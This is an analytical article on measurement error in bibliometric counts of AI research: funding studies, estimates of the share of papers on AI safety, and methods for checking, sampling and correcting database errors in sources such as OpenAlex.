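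OpenAlex lists the amount of each award in the funder's own currency, so an analyst who read yen as dollars would overstate the value of the roughly 873,000 Japanese grants in its records more than a hundredfold.

Funders may soon rely more on these data. More than 90 of them have used Researchfish, a service where researchers report what their grants produced, but it closes on 31 July 2027. Harrison and Demes, who work for Europe PMC and OpenAlex, argue that open databases should replace it. Applicants would also benefit from better data, because the false links to watch-listed organizations described earlier can delay a grant.

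### Two studies of who pays for AI research

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) define AI research as papers from ten leading conferences. They analysed 49,811 of these papers using funding data from Scopus, which extracts it mainly from acknowledgements. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022.

Missing data can't easily explain the rise in the share of company-funded papers between 2016 and 2020. If the true share had stayed level, Scopus's detection rate for company funding would have had to almost triple. The fall by 2022 is much less certain. If Scopus found 85% of company-funded papers in 2020 but only 70% in 2022, a constant true share would appear to drop from 11% to 9%. Gnewuch and Ruas also could not match NeurIPS in Scopus and used ICML instead, so their trend leaves out one of the main places where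 companies publish.

They also found that company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for "non-funded" papers. The "non-funded" group includes papers whose funding Scopus missed, and an incomplete record could easily lack both funders and citations. The comparison between company and other funding is more reliable because Scopus recorded a funder for both groups.

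Another of their results is weak for a reason unrelated to the database. They report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. Each percentage is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers (570 / 4,801 and 893 / 25,190). An h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so the larger group would score lower even if its papers were just as highly cited. The medians are better evidence that company-funded papers receive more citations.

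Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) define AI research very differently in *Open Science, Closed Models*. They studied 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite at least one of 590 foundation models, which are large models that other researchers can use or adapt. They used a language model to extract the funders from the papers' own text, but 44% of the papers had no funding statement, and 48% were grouped under "no identified funding".

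Papers with only public funding were 4.7 percentage points more likely than papers with no identified funding to extend a model, for example by training it further. Papers with only private funding were 6.3 points more likely. Missing funding statements probably make both differences too small. If 30% of the "no identified funding" group had public money and behaved like other publicly funded papers, the true difference for public funding would be 6.7 points (4.7 / 0.7). Comparisons between public and private funding don't have this problem. Publicly funded papers were about five points more likely than privately funded ones to involve models that anyone can download.

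Trišović and Sivaloganathan used OpenAlex's affiliation data to identify authors' countries and employers, and one of their findings changes with the quality of that data. Papers that acknowledged cloud-computing credits from companies were 3.8 points less likely to involve downloadable models. Among the 61,689 papers with complete country data, the difference shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Only 940 papers acknowledged such credits, so a larger sample is needed to test this result.

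Missing affiliations may also exaggerate the reported decline in industry's share of research. The share of computer science papers with an industry author fell from 19.2% in 2018–2022 to 9.1% in 2023–2025. Trišović and Sivaloganathan kept papers without affiliations in their sample, apparently counting them as having no industry author. If more of the recent papers lacked affiliations, as Jahn found for major publishers' journal articles from 2025, industry's share would seem to fall. Among collaborations between authors in different rich countries, where the countries are known, the share fell by about a quarter, from 41.3% to 31.0%, compared with about half overall. Some of the decline is therefore probably real.

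The comparison of countries depends on how consistently authors report funding. The method found public funding on about 64% of Chinese papers and 37% of papers from the Global South, a group that excludes China. The true shares could be equal only if the method detected publicly funded papers from the Global South 58% as often as publicly funded Chinese ones. Counting the papers without a funding statement in each group would show whether that is plausible.

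The two studies can't be combined into one estimate of private funding. Trišović and Sivaloganathan count philanthropic foundations as private funders, while Gnewuch and Ruas group them with governments.

### How much AI research is about safety?

A funder looking for neglected subjects might ask what share of AI research concerns safety. ETO publishes an estimate, and Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* treated the 2024 version as a sign of neglect. No funder appears to have said publicly that it based its grants on the estimate.

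| Released | Papers published | Safety papers | Share of AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% |
| 2025 | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3% |

The first two rows come from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. The last row is a calculation from the current data. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 papers with American authors, or 21% of the total, so the total is about 56,000. The same calculation for ETO's figures on all AI research gives about 1.85 million papers.

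The rise from 2% to 3% may partly reflect a change in the data. In the 2025 version, 30% of the safety papers, or about 13,500, had American authors. The new version has only 11,829 such papers, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output grew over the period. ETO updated its data sources and its matching of organizations in October 2025, which probably explains the drop. The apparent fall in America's share of safety research, from 30% to 21%, is therefore not good evidence of a decline.

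ETO's *How we define AI safety* uses a broad definition that covers robustness, explainability and unwanted bias as well as keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, but leaves out most work on privacy. ETO staff labelled 2,806 papers by hand, and when a second person labelled 256 of them, the two agreed 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 rules, mostly based on keywords, and trained a classifier on the labels the rules produced.

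ETO reports a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% for this classifier. If those scores held across all AI papers, its total would be about 9% too high. But ETO chose the test papers partly because they might concern safety. Its published scores imply that about 31% of the test papers did, and that the classifier wrongly labelled about 13% of the rest as safety papers. At that rate it would have mislabelled about 235,000 of the 1.85 million AI papers, four times as many as it labelled in total. The real false-positive rate, which nobody has measured, must therefore be 3% or less.

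The estimate depends heavily on that unknown rate. With recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{measured share} - f}{r - f}$$

With a measured share of 3% and a recall of 80%, the true share would be:

| False-positive rate | True share of safety papers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 1.3% |

Hand-checking a few hundred randomly chosen papers that the classifier had labelled as safety research would narrow this range considerably.

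The choice of denominator matters less here. ETO's total for AI includes nearly 200,000 papers on AI in medicine. Removing them would raise the safety share from 3.0% to 3.4%, if none of them were safety papers.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* also estimates AI safety's share of research, but only among the 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026. It excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model read each title and abstract and labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Its definition of AI safety is narrower than ETO's and puts fairness and truthfulness in separate categories. Without 2026, the share is about 3.0%. This matches ETO's figure only by coincidence, because ETO counts a broader subject across a far larger literature.

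The conference estimate also depends on what counts as safety. It includes 457 papers on "alignment training", some of which probably describe methods that also make models more useful. Leaving out that category would lower the share from 4.2% to 3.4%. The post includes the model's reasoning for each paper but gives no precision or recall figures.

According to the post, safety's share of conference papers rose more than 25-fold, from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. But the 2019 figure rests on only nine papers. If the language model missed another nine because researchers described such work differently then, the rise would be about 14-fold. Either rise is steep enough that an average over several years can make the subject look more neglected than it is now. ETO's 3% covers 2019 to 2024, so it is a poor guide to the share in 2026.

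Neither estimate measures money. The conference study also searched acknowledgements, and found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 safety papers and the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. The search missed some credits, but the true order would be reversed only if the search was more than 12 times as likely to detect a credit to Open Philanthropy as one to the Long-Term Future Fund. To compare what the two got for their money, an analyst would also need to know how much each spent on the research behind those papers.

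## Checking and correcting the data

Nobody has measured the false-positive rate behind the estimate that 3% of AI research concerns safety, although an analyst could do so in a few days by reading a random sample of papers and counting how often the database is wrong. Many of the error rates in earlier sections come from checks like this, and their usefulness depends on how many papers the researchers read and how they chose them.

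### How many papers to check

A small sample is compatible with a wide range of error rates. When Elazar and Antoniak checked OpenAlex's data on computer scientists, they found topic errors in 2 of 20 papers (10%) and author errors in 9 of 20 profiles (45%). The 95% ranges for the true rates are about 3% to 30% for topics and 26% to 66% for authors. (Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.) We can conclude little from the topic result, since a 3% error rate would hardly affect most counts and a 30% rate could ruin them.

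The number of papers an analyst needs to check is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{3.84 \times p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

where $p$ is the expected error rate and $e$ is the acceptable margin on either side of it.

| Margin of error | Papers needed if about 10% are wrong | Papers needed if about 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 96 |
| 5 points | 140 | 380 |
| 2 points | 860 | 2,400 |
| 1 point | 3,500 | 9,600 |

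Halving the margin of error takes four times as many papers. The size of the database hardly matters, so a random sample of 400 papers is about as informative for a database of 250 million as for one of 50,000.

About 400 papers are enough for many purposes. Mongeon and colleagues aimed for a margin of 5 points in checking disagreements between OpenAlex and Web of Science. Méndez Isla, Mauro and Kozlowski (2025), in *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research*, read 522 papers for each of four search methods, which gave margins of about 4 points. They had already worked out their rules for which papers should count by reading other samples of the same size, so they weren't testing the rules on the papers they had used to write them.

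Detecting a change in a classifier's precision takes more hand checking than measuring its precision once. Suppose precision falls from 85% to 80% between two years. If recall stayed the same, this would raise the count by about 6%. An analyst would need to check about 900 labelled papers from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Many of the hand checks described earlier were smaller than that, so they couldn't rule out a drift large enough to distort a year's growth figure.

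### Sampling by year, country and publisher

A simple random sample gives little information about small groups. The United States had about 7% of the country credits in the latest AI Index, so a sample of 400 would include around 30 American papers. If three of them were wrong, the American error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%, which is too wide a range to compare with China's.

It is better to draw a separate sample of perhaps 200 papers from each group the report compares. To get the overall error rate, the analyst then has to weight the results by group size. If the error rate is 5% in a country with 30% of the papers, 10% in another with 12%, and 20% in the rest of the world, the overall rate is 14.3%. A plain average of the three rates would give 11.7%.

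Year, country and publisher are the most useful ways to divide the data because error rates tend to vary with them. An overall error rate of 5% would barely affect a ranking if the errors were spread evenly, but it could move a country several places if they all came from one publisher with a tenth of the papers and a 50% error rate.

### What a hand check misses

Reading papers labelled as AI measures precision but not recall. To measure recall, someone also has to read papers without the label, and AI papers are rare among them. If 0.5% of the unlabelled papers are about AI, a random sample of 400 will contain about two.

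One solution is to sample more heavily where mistakes are likely. Statistics Canada does this when it checks whether two records belong to the same person. It typically groups pairs of records by how strongly the software rates the match, then draws a sample of pairs for clerks to review, according to *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024). Someone checking an AI classifier could similarly sample more of the papers that narrowly missed the AI label, then weight the results to account for the oversampling.

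Méndez Isla and colleagues used a substitute that took less work. They pooled all the relevant papers they had found by hand and calculated the share each search method had retrieved. The best method retrieved 52%, but its true recall is probably lower because the pool contains no papers that all four methods missed.

The human labels can also be wrong. The Open University's *The CSO Classifier* describes a mistake in the test data for the program that the AI Index now uses to identify AI papers. The developers had added broader topics to the ones that human readers chose, including some that none of the tested programs could return. Correcting the mistake raised every program's recall by about 5%, but the differences between programs remained. A faulty test set can therefore give the right ranking of programs but the wrong recall, which matters because correcting a count requires accurate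 recall.

### Checking author profiles

A test of author disambiguation can mislead even if every label in it is right. Binette and colleagues, who study how to tell apart inventors in US patents, warn that precision measured on a benchmark (a set of people whose records researchers have already sorted) is often close to 100% when the true precision is much lower.

A program that groups papers by author can be precise on a small benchmark but imprecise in a large database, because the benchmark contains too few people to confuse with one another. Suppose the program finds every pair of papers by the same author but also wrongly joins one in every million pairs by different authors. A benchmark of 1,000 authors with 10 papers each has 45,000 pairs by the same author and about 50 million by different authors, so the program makes about 50 false matches and its precision is 99.9%. A database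 of a million such authors has a thousand times as many pairs by the same author but a million times as many by different authors. The same program makes about 50 million false matches and 45 million correct ones, so its precision is 47%.

Binette and colleagues recommend taking a sample of people and finding every record that belongs to each one in the full database. The analyst can then see which records a profile is missing and which of its records belong to someone else. The work is slow, particularly for common names. Analysts who pick people by drawing papers at random will get too many prolific authors and have to give them less weight.

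They also suggest tracking a few figures that don't need checking by hand, such as the average number of records per person and the share of people who have a namesake. A sudden jump in either between two releases suggests a fault in the software, but a constant error would not show up.

OpenAlex publishes a script that automates the search for missing and misplaced works on a single profile.

### Comparing two databases

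Comparing OpenAlex with Scopus or Web of Science is much faster than reading random papers, because software can find the disagreements. Mongeon and colleagues' procedure is a good model. They matched records by DOI and listed every disagreement on document type, language, year and number of authors. They then looked up a random sample of each kind on the journals' websites.

The last step is essential because either database can be wrong. When Web of Science labelled an article as English and OpenAlex did not, Web of Science was wrong in about half of the cases that Mongeon and colleagues checked. When the databases disagreed on the number of authors and the paper had no group author, OpenAlex was right about three-quarters of the time. Mongeon and colleagues also cite a study that found more than 20% of author addresses missing from Web of Science, so a subscription database is not a reliable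 standard for correcting other data.

Sometimes the two databases just follow different rules. If a paper lists two people and a research group with ten members, Web of Science typically counts three authors. OpenAlex counts two or 12, depending on whether the journal's page lists the members. Under fractional counting, the first author's country could get a third, a half or a twelfth of the paper.

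Different rules about dates can also make papers seem to be missing. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* examined 1,645 links between papers and institutions that appeared only in OpenAlex's results for 2020 to 2025. For 574 of them, Scopus had the paper but dated it 2026. The cases came from journals and institutions where the databases differed most, so the proportions are not error rates for either database as a whole.

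A comparison also can't detect errors that both databases share, as Mongeon and colleagues point out. If a publisher registers the wrong date and both databases copy it, the records match and the error goes unnoticed. The error rate from a comparison is therefore a minimum.

### Comparing two snapshots

Running the same analysis on two snapshots of one database shows which results depend on when the analyst downloaded the data. Jahn (2025) made this comparison in *Decrease in affiliation metadata*, reported that affiliations had been lost in the Walden release, and gave OpenAlex a detailed description of the problem to help fix it.

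The comparison is most informative for a year that ended long ago. The number of papers published in 2020 is now fixed, so any change in the 2020 count must come from changes in the data. An analyst can match works by their OpenAlex IDs and divide the change into parts, as in this invented example.

| AI papers from 2020 | Papers |
|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | 100,000 |
| Works added to the database | +4,000 |
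| Works deleted or merged | −1,000 |
| Existing works that gained the AI label | +12,000 |
| Existing works that lost the AI label | −3,000 |
| Later snapshot | 112,000 |

Of the 12,000 extra papers, 3,000 come from better coverage and 9,000 from relabelling. If the analyst had used the old snapshot for 2020 and the new one for 2021, all 12,000 would have affected the apparent growth.

Repairs cause these changes as often as faults do. In February 2026, Priem announced a correction that changed the recorded repository of 44 million works and the open-access status of 9 million. Counts can also change without any error or repair. Stanford HAI dates each paper by its most recent version, so a 2023 preprint moves into the 2024 total if a journal publishes it in 2024.

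Users have to keep their own old snapshots to make these comparisons. OpenAlex used to offer an online tool for comparing its data before and after the Walden rebuild, but Mantena notes that the tool was no longer available by 13 December 2025 because OpenAlex had stopped updating the old data. Users who keep a copy should replace all of it when OpenAlex changes its affiliation matching, rather than download only the latest changes.

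Comparing two snapshots of a database misses errors that are in both, as does comparing two databases. The false rise and fall in China's output, for example, would appear in any two snapshots that contained the same CNKI records.

### Comparing with a complete list

None of these checks finds a paper missing from every database. For that, an analyst needs a complete list for a small part of the field, such as the accepted papers on a conference's website. The analyst can draw 400 titles at random, search for each one in OpenAlex, and look by hand for any that the search doesn't find, in case the title changed. If OpenAlex had 340 of them, its coverage of that conference would be between about 81% and 88%. Repeating the check for an earlier year would show whether coverage had changed.

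OpenAlex's document type fields can contradict one another, so Stanford HAI's AI Index already checks its records against DBLP, the computer science bibliography, to tell conference papers from journal articles. It matches the records by DOI or by title and year. These matches could also show how many of DBLP's conference papers are missing from OpenAlex, but Stanford HAI doesn't give that figure in its method note.

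A university department's staff list can also be used to check author records. The analyst compares each person's own publication list with their OpenAlex profile to find missing papers, papers by namesakes and wrong affiliations. But the results may not apply to everyone in AI. Established researchers are more likely to maintain a good publication list, while the errors in the arXiv audit mostly affected junior researchers.

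### Changing the definition of AI

China's lead in AI papers held under all four methods that CSET compared. Méndez Isla and colleagues ran a similar test with four definitions of research that combines neuroscience and computer science, two based on keywords and two on citations between the fields. The overlap between any two definitions was surprisingly small, at 3% to 54% of the papers they found, and precision ranged from 40% to 62%.

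All four definitions showed strong growth since 2010, but the citation-based counts rose more slowly because recent papers have had less time to collect citations. The papers' subjects differed even more between definitions, so a map of the field's main subjects would mostly reflect the definition used. Depression and related psychiatric topics made up about 20% of the papers under one keyword definition and 2% under the citation-based ones. Machine-learning algorithms were prominent under the citation-based definitions and almost absent under the keyword ones.

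Agreement between definitions is weaker evidence if they draw on the same database. All four definitions used Web of Science, which leaves out much of computer science's conference literature. An analyst counting AI papers should, if possible, repeat the count with a different database as well as a different definition.

### Correcting a count for known errors

If the error rates are known, an analyst can correct the total without finding the individual mistakes, using the formula applied earlier to AI safety papers. It comes from writing the measured share $m$ in terms of the true share $p$, the recall $r$ and the false-positive rate $f$:

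$$m = r\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

In the earlier example of a classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the measured share of AI papers was 1.89% at first and 9.9% later. The formula returns the true shares:

$$\frac{0.0189 - 0.01}{0.9 - 0.01} = 1\% \qquad \frac{0.099 - 0.01}{0.9 - 0.01} = 10\%$$

The corrected figures therefore show the true tenfold growth.

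When the subject is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can greatly change the corrected share. A measured share of 1.89% would mean a true share of 1.55% if the false-positive rate were 0.5% instead of 1%, and 0.44% if it were 1.5%. For the later measurement of 9.9%, the same range of rates gives a true share between 9.5% and 10.5%, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

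Measuring such a low false-positive rate requires reading many papers. If someone checks 400 papers that are not about AI and finds four that the classifier labelled as AI, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.5%. At the upper end, the formula gives a negative number of AI papers.

For a rare subject, effort is usually better spent measuring precision. The true share also equals the measured share times precision divided by recall. In the first year of the example, precision was about 48%, and checking 400 labelled papers would measure it to within 5 points. If recall is 0.9, the true share is then between about 0.9% and 1.1%. But precision changes as AI becomes more common, so the analyst has to measure it again for each year and country. The false-positive rate can stay the same, so one good measurement may last for several years.

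Both methods fail if the error rates drift and the analyst doesn't notice. Suppose AI stays at 10% of all papers, but missing abstracts lower recall from 0.9 to 0.75. The measured share falls from 9.9% to 8.4%. A correction that still uses 0.9 gives 8.3%, so AI's share appears to have shrunk by a sixth.

Error rates that differ between countries cause a similar problem. Suppose 5% of papers in both China and the United States are about AI, and recall is 0.9 in both, but the false-positive rate is 2% for Chinese papers and 0.5% for American ones. If the analyst corrects both with the average rate of 1.25%, China's share comes out at 5.8% and the American share at 4.2%. The corrected figures show a Chinese lead that doesn't exist, and readers may trust them more than the raw figures because they have been corrected.

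### Repairing the records

Repairing the database helps everyone who uses it, unlike a statistical correction, which fixes only one total. OpenAlex's member institutions now make some of these repairs by correcting the links between affiliation lines and institutions. OpenAlex says changes take effect within a day, so two analysts who download data a few days apart can get different totals.

Anyone could once submit corrections through the French ministry's Works-Magnet tool, but that route has closed. OpenAlex says it doesn't have the resources to moderate requests from every user, although non-members with an urgent problem can write to it. The current scheme probably improves recall more than precision, because a university has a stronger reason to add its missing papers than to remove papers that belong to someone else. OpenAlex could test this by publishing how many links its curators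 have added and removed.

The Leiden Ranking, which ranks universities by their publications, has had an open edition based on OpenAlex since 2023. Its designers at CWTS, a Leiden University research centre, propose decentralised curation, in which each organisation that supplies data corrects its own part. For example, a publisher fixes a missing affiliation, and ROR fixes a faulty entry for an institution. Everyone can use the corrected data, whereas a correction inside Scopus helps only its subscribers. But no single organisation is responsible for the final result, and corrections can take a long time when a publisher has little reason to make them.

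The Leiden team also avoided many errors by narrowing the data. Mongeon and colleagues report that the open edition used only about 9.3 million English-language articles and reviews, from international journals that cite one another. Its results resembled those of the edition based on Web of Science, though some universities moved a few places. Dalhousie University was 15th in Canada in the Web of Science edition and 13th in the open one. The same restriction would work badly for AI because it leaves out most conference papers and preprints.

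Publishers could prevent many affiliation errors by sending each institution's ROR identifier to Crossref along with its name. ROR encourages members of Crossref and DataCite to do this. OpenAlex would then not have to infer which institution an address refers to. Older papers would still need matching, and if some publishers adopted the identifiers before others, countries whose researchers publish with the early adopters would appear to increase their share of research.

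For preprints, software can read the affiliation from the paper itself. COMET (2026), a project to improve open research metadata, trained a small language model to do this and released affiliations for all of arXiv up to December 2025. These data could reduce the large "unknown" category in counts of AI papers by country. But a report that used them only for new papers would introduce another series break.

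The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex* lists every work in OpenAlex and shows whether CSET's classifier labeled it as relevant to AI. The file is free and CSET updates it monthly, so anyone can compare a published count of AI papers with one based on CSET's definition without building a classifier.

The field for AI has three values: true, false, and blank for works that CSET did not classify, mainly because they have no English title or abstract. Treating blanks as "not AI" would cause a large error. If 40% of a country's papers are blank and 10% of the rest are about AI, the country's AI share would appear to be 6%. Leaving out the blanks gives 10%, which is correct only if AI is equally common among the unclassified papers.

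### What report makers disclose

The three organisations that publish the best-known counts describe how they define AI, but they differ in how much they disclose about accuracy.

| | AI Index | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI paper | Labelled computer science by OpenAlex, then labelled AI by the CSO Classifier | Has one of two OpenAlex concepts | Resembles papers with arXiv's AI tags |
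| Published error rate | None | None | Precision of 89% and recall of 87% on arXiv papers |
| Hand checks described | Patents, responsible AI and the 100 most cited papers | None | AI safety papers |
| Stated weakness | May miss AI papers outside computer science | Affiliations available for about 51% of AI papers | Labels are imprecise and leave out non-English works |

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for the AI Index's classifier as Stanford HAI uses it. The developers tested an earlier version on 70 papers about the Semantic Web, natural language processing and data mining, which 21 experts had labelled with detailed topics. That test helps measure how well the program can tell one computing topic from another. But most of the 70 papers are probably about AI or something close to it, so the test can't measure how often the program labels other computer science papers as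 AI. Stanford HAI has also extended the program and uses a January 2025 version of its topic list, which has 2,369 AI topics.

Stanford HAI does check some of its other data by hand. For papers on responsible AI, for example, people verified those with the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model screened the rest. A similar check of the main publication count would not take long. At two minutes per abstract, one person could read 400 in about 13 hours, though measuring disagreement would require a second reader.

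The OECD's *OpenAlex Methodological note* describes its AI counts as "likely to be conservative" because they leave out some papers on subjects such as computer vision. This is a reasonable guess about recall, but the counts could still be too high if enough of the papers counted are not about AI. Readers can't rule that out without a measurement of precision.

CSET discloses the most, and outsiders can use its figures to attempt a correction. But those figures come from arXiv, where AI is much more common than in the scientific literature as a whole. A hand-checked sample from CSET's full collection would be more useful than another test on arXiv.

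### What a report should state

A report that counts AI papers should give:

- the date of the snapshot, and whether every year in the series comes from it
- the definition of an AI paper, including the version of any classifier or subject labels
- precision and recall on papers from the same database, with the number of papers checked and separate results by year and country
- the share of papers with no known country in each year, and whether the national shares include them
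- the counting method, and what the national shares are percentages of
- earlier years' totals, recalculated with the new data and method
- whether the main findings hold under another definition of AI or in another database
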